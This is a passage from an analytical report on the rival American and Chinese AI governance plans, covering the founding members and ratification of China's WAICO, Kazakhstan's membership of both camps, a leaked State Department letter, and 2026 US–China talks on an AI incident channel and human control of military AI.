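The speech contained more specific offers than the 2025 plan. Over the next five years, China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarised a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin. It would also promote its AI weather-warning system, Mazu, in 30 countries and set up AI application centres with regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and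 BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China.

The training pledge of 1,000 places a year is modest when spread over so many countries. The main UN grouping of developing countries has more than 130 members, so each would get fewer than eight places a year on average. That could still make a difference to a small ministry with no AI specialists, though much depends on whether a "place" means a two-week seminar or a full degree. Xi made these offers on China's behalf, so China can start on them before WAICO is running.

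### The members

Eight more countries signed two weeks after the ceremony, bringing the total to 37. Dominica's ambassador to China signed on 30 July, and representatives of Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership, but did not say which country had joined last.

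Official announcements and press reports together identify 16 of the 29 original signatories. For the others, Reuters gave only regional totals, as TNW reported.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and five others | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia and eight others | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
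| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

The United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Argentina, Australia and all the EU countries are absent. The unnamed thirty-eighth member could in theory be one of them, but China would surely have publicized that. Germany did not join, although it sent a representative to Ma's roundtable in 2025. The regional totals don't show whether India, Saudi Arabia or South Africa signed, because many of the Asian and African members' names are missing.

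Apart from China, few of the known members develop advanced AI. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said his country was one of the few with its own large language models. Prime reported that he expected membership to help Russia learn from others and sell its technology abroad. Most other members are more likely to want equipment, training and affordable models, which China can supply without a treaty. WAICO would add to this if it gave them a say in the terms of supply, or if members other than China also contributed.

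### Ratification

By signing the agreement, the founders stated their intention to join, but each still has to consent to be bound by it. The standing committee of China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

China was the first member to ratify. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said on 9 November that this showed China's sincerity about setting up the organisation, Xinhua reported. Guo also said China would work to get WAICO operating, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. The organisation was therefore still in preparation nearly four months after the ceremony.

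Russia followed within two weeks. The Russian state news site Vesti reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and that the foreign ministry was to notify the Chinese government. In treaty law, acceptance binds a state just as ratification does. The instruction to notify Beijing suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined.

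China and Russia are the only members known to have taken this step by early December 2026. It is unclear whether two members are enough to bring the agreement into force. China does not appear to have named a head for WAICO or announced its first programme.

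## How commentators read the two visions

The American and Chinese plans share several practical aims. Their sharpest disagreement is over who sets the terms on which other countries get AI.

| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Global technological dominance | AI as an international public good |
| International bodies | Argue for American approaches inside them, and prefer agreements among small groups of allies | Make the UN the main channel |
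| Openness of models | Encourage open-weight models, but leave the choice to developers | Encourage open-source cooperation, limited to "non-sensitive" resources |
| Safety | Government research and testing, mainly for national security | Risk assessments, stricter rules for riskier systems, shared warnings |
| Offer to other countries | The full AI technology stack, for those that join America's alliance | Infrastructure, training and joint laboratories for the Global South, in unspecified amounts |

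Both governments want more electricity and data centres, support open models, and favour research into how models reach their answers. Neither plan would require companies to get approval before releasing a model. They disagree about chips, because the United States wants to deny China the best ones and China wants to remove such barriers. They also disagree about authority, since China would put the UN at the centre and the United States would rather work with allies it chooses.

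Early press coverage treated the plans mainly as moves in a contest. In July 2025 Dawn described the American plan as a way to stay ahead of China, and Outlook Business ran a headline saying China was launching WAICO to counter Western dominance. Longer analyses followed in 2026, but analysts writing before July 2026 could only guess who would join WAICO.

### Chinese influence and American withdrawal

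WAICO's critics see it as a way for China to spread its own rules. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Leiden University researcher Basu (2026) expected Beijing to build agreement among WAICO's members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Basu argued that China used to seek influence mainly by exporting equipment such as 5G networks and facial recognition, but now also wants to rewrite norms so that AI governance abroad mirrors the Communist Party's control at home.

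There is some evidence for this. China and Zambia co-chair a group of 80 countries and UN entities that runs seminars on AI capacity building. China has also opened AI cooperation centres with the BRICS countries and with Laos. Basu thought WAICO would probably help expand these centres, but also warned that a Chinese company's language model might censor material on subjects such as the right to protest, wherever it runs.

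But much of this influence doesn't depend on WAICO. China won consensus for its UN resolution two years before the organisation existed, and WAICO has no known power to impose a standard on anyone. Basu conceded that governments which block websites or shut down the internet mostly do so for domestic reasons. China and Russia have not converted the developing world to their views on internet governance after a decade of diplomacy. Censorship inside models is a more concrete worry, although engineers with the skill to find it can retrain an open-weight model to remove it.

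Basu's observation that developing countries had not backed China's new institution was true in May 2026 but is now out of date. By the end of July, 37 governments, most of them from the developing world, had signed the treaty. Their signatures show that they will join an organisation under Chinese leadership, but not that Brazil or Indonesia would vote with China on, for example, surveillance standards. A contested vote at the UN or the ITU would be a much better test of that.

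A second group of commentators puts more of the blame on Washington. Okolo (2026), in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building*, wrote that by January 2026 the United States had shut down USAID, the agency behind most American digital aid, and the State Department had dismissed diplomats and experts from its cyber bureau. Meanwhile, Chinese workshops in Shanghai and Beijing had drawn participants from more than 40 countries, and African researchers were increasingly using DeepSeek's Chinese models because they cost less than American ones.

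Okolo objected mainly that the American plan offers exports to countries that also need trained staff, regulators and research of their own. Under a State Department deal with the drone company Zipline, for example, the department would pay up to $150 million to expand deliveries of medical supplies in Africa, but only if African governments signed contracts worth $400 million. Okolo doubted that governments with heavy debts could afford those contracts.

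The timing weakens this explanation somewhat. China published its governance initiative in 2023 and won more than 140 co-sponsors for its UN resolution in July 2024, when the American aid programmes were still running. The American retreat probably helped China promote WAICO, but China was already gathering support before it. Better American aid would not have kept Russia, Belarus, Cuba or Iran out of WAICO. The explanation is more convincing for Ethiopia or Indonesia, which deal with both powers.

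Chinese scholars have held their own government to a standard similar to Okolo's. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University study of AI governance since the Chinese plan, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) argued that cooperation must go beyond equipment purchases, access to platforms and short training courses, or it could create a new kind of technological dependence. They wanted long-term work on local computing power, data, safety testing and models for languages with little digital text. The 5,000 training places China has promised would meet only a small part of this.

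### Alliances or global bodies

American officials have themselves made the case for alliances. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

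The argument for working with allies is that countries that share suppliers and security interests have reasons to keep to a deal, while a global body gives rivals a chance to shape the rules. Some of the best support for this argument comes from Basu, a critic of the administration. If Basu is right that China can assemble a bloc in WAICO and take it to the UN, a seat at the UN is worth less to Washington.

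However, American companies that sell abroad will still face the standards other countries adopt, and the US government can't vote against those standards if it doesn't take part. This is presumably why the American plan recommended arguing inside international bodies, though the administration's diplomats have only partly followed that advice. Okolo added that rules written by rich countries and imposed on the rest lack legitimacy. Trump's export order is meant to get the world to adopt American "governance models", but the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law that other countries could copy.

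The export strategy has had mixed results. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), which drew on figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Google's Gemma had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's Llama 227 million. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but the gap is very large. American companies are much stronger in chips, where buyers have fewer alternatives.

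Yao and colleagues came closest to arguing that the two governments differ more in tone than in substance. They found that both avoid legislating early so as not to restrict their own companies, and that both settle their testing systems, compliance templates and risk categories at home, then promote them abroad to draw other countries into their ecosystems. The study is otherwise favourable to China's position, which makes this comparison more credible.

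Judging by events since the plans came out, both governments seem willing to share AI until it becomes sensitive. Chinese officials promote open models, but Beijing has been weighing limits on foreign access to its best ones, according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral. American officials promise partners the full AI stack while holding back the most advanced models.

This reading fits domestic regulation and open models well, but fits chips and the UN poorly. An export ban that denies a Chinese developer the processors it wants is more than a difference of tone. Yao and colleagues also found that governments agree at a minimal level on model testing and safety reviews, but are far apart on technological sovereignty, data flows and supply chains. The study cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that by 2028 differing national laws will force about 70% of multinational companies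 to run separate AI systems in different jurisdictions.

### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

Many governments would prefer to deal with both powers. Okolo gave Malaysia as an example and expected other countries to follow it so that they would not depend too much on one partner. Kazakhstan has gone furthest, joining Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and signing the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

Assel Bitabar, in RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, wrote that Kazakhstan joined both because it needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules. Its economy depends on oil, and the government hopes AI will help it diversify. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and its two flagship Kazakh-language models use weights that Meta published. An American developer, Firebird, is a partner in a planned $10 billion data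 centre project at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, where the AI minister expects 100,000 advanced chips.

Kazakhstan also gets AI technology from China. It launched another national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI, according to Alekeyev (2026), in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had a prominent place at the Shanghai conference, where he sat beside Xi and spoke before the UN secretary-general.

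In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter opposing such arrangements, addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to TechCentral, the draft called Pax Silica "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" and said countries could not combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It named neither China nor WAICO, but an unnamed American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". The State Department declined to comment on the leak.

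The draft letter goes well beyond what the countries agreed to. The Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding, so the letter would add a condition after governments had signed. At least ten of the addressees are not in Pax Silica, and for them the letter would serve as a warning about a group they might want to join later.

Critics responded quickly. The China analyst Rui Ma argued that the letter could do Washington more harm than good, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. She thought other countries would see one power using supply chains as a weapon and the other offering open technology, and she warned that alliances are not permanent. Li Yong, of the China Society for WTO Studies, accused Washington of "drawing a digital curtain" to split the world market. Several developers concluded that countries should build their own systems and depend on neither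 side. The Next Web fairly said that funding such systems would be harder than proposing them.

Washington had still not sent the letter by 9 November, according to Alekeyev, and there has been no public sign of it since. Kazakhstan has not commented publicly or left either group. The leaked threat evidently did not stop business with American companies, since two Kazakh telecoms companies signed an initial agreement with Firebird's local company to build a data centre on 2 October, seven weeks after the leak.

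Alekeyev wrote in the Astana Times that Kazakhstan offers Washington support for norms and a place to promote them, and offers Beijing its presence in a new institution. Kazakhstan also has to deal with American companies, because its AI law requires owners of AI systems to label synthetic content, and American firms own most of the popular tools for making it. Alekeyev thought Kazakhstan could gain some influence over rules that are still forming, but also saw the letter as a sign of how little room it has to maneuver.

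Belonging to both groups has demanded little of Kazakhstan so far. Pax Silica imposes few duties, and Kazakhstan is not known to have ratified the WAICO agreement, so it could still avoid being bound by it. American export licences put much more pressure on the country than the letter does. RUSI reports that waiting for a licence delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and Washington could slow the Ekibastuz project in the same way.

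Kazakhstan has joined WAICO without moving off American chips, which also counts against the stronger claims about Chinese influence. Other countries may not be able to do the same, because Kazakhstan has critical minerals that both powers want and most small states have less to bargain with. Yao and colleagues warned that once a country connects to one power's ecosystem, that ecosystem's technical interfaces and data rules tend to keep the country there.

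The overlap between the two groups does not seem to have grown. In early November, Kazakhstan was still the only country known to belong to both. WAICO had 38 members in both mid-August and November, and Pax Silica had 25 signatories in both August and October. The leak may have discouraged some governments from joining a second group, or the willing ones may already have joined. Fourteen of WAICO's members have not been publicly identified, so some of them could also have signed the AI Opportunity Statement.

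### Catastrophic risk and direct talks

Neither plan explains how the United States and China would act together against a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a powerful AI system. The American plan's tests are domestic, and the Chinese plan includes shared warnings but no procedure for them.

Yao and colleagues went further, calling on states to agree which risks are intolerable, including loss of control over highly autonomous systems, misjudgements by autonomous weapons, and AI attacks on power grids or financial networks. They also wanted humans to keep the final say in strategic decisions. Recognising the political obstacles, they recommended starting with problems that cross borders, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of models. They also favoured informal talks between experts, which can continue when official channels are blocked.

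The two governments have since begun to talk about these risks directly, outside both plans. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, but the talks did not continue. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University researchers called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

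Reuters reported in July that the US and China planned to hold a first session of AI talks in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese commentators attributed American interest in the talks to WAICO's success and a fear of falling behind, Asia Times reported. That explanation does not fit the dates well, since the two countries' leaders had agreed to talk two months before WAICO was founded.

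Xi's visit to Washington in late September brought the first specific result. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House, using the administration's preferred term for AI, also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

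On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

If a model accidentally caused a cyberattack, a quick explanation through an alert channel might stop the other government from treating the attack as deliberate. But a warning also reveals a weakness to a rival, so each side has a reason to delay. As of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether the dialogue has held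 a formal session yet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent first described the scope as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". The second version might allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small engagement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

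The two countries are still competing while they talk. Washington tightened its chip rules in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that this rivalry would not affect the military pledge. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
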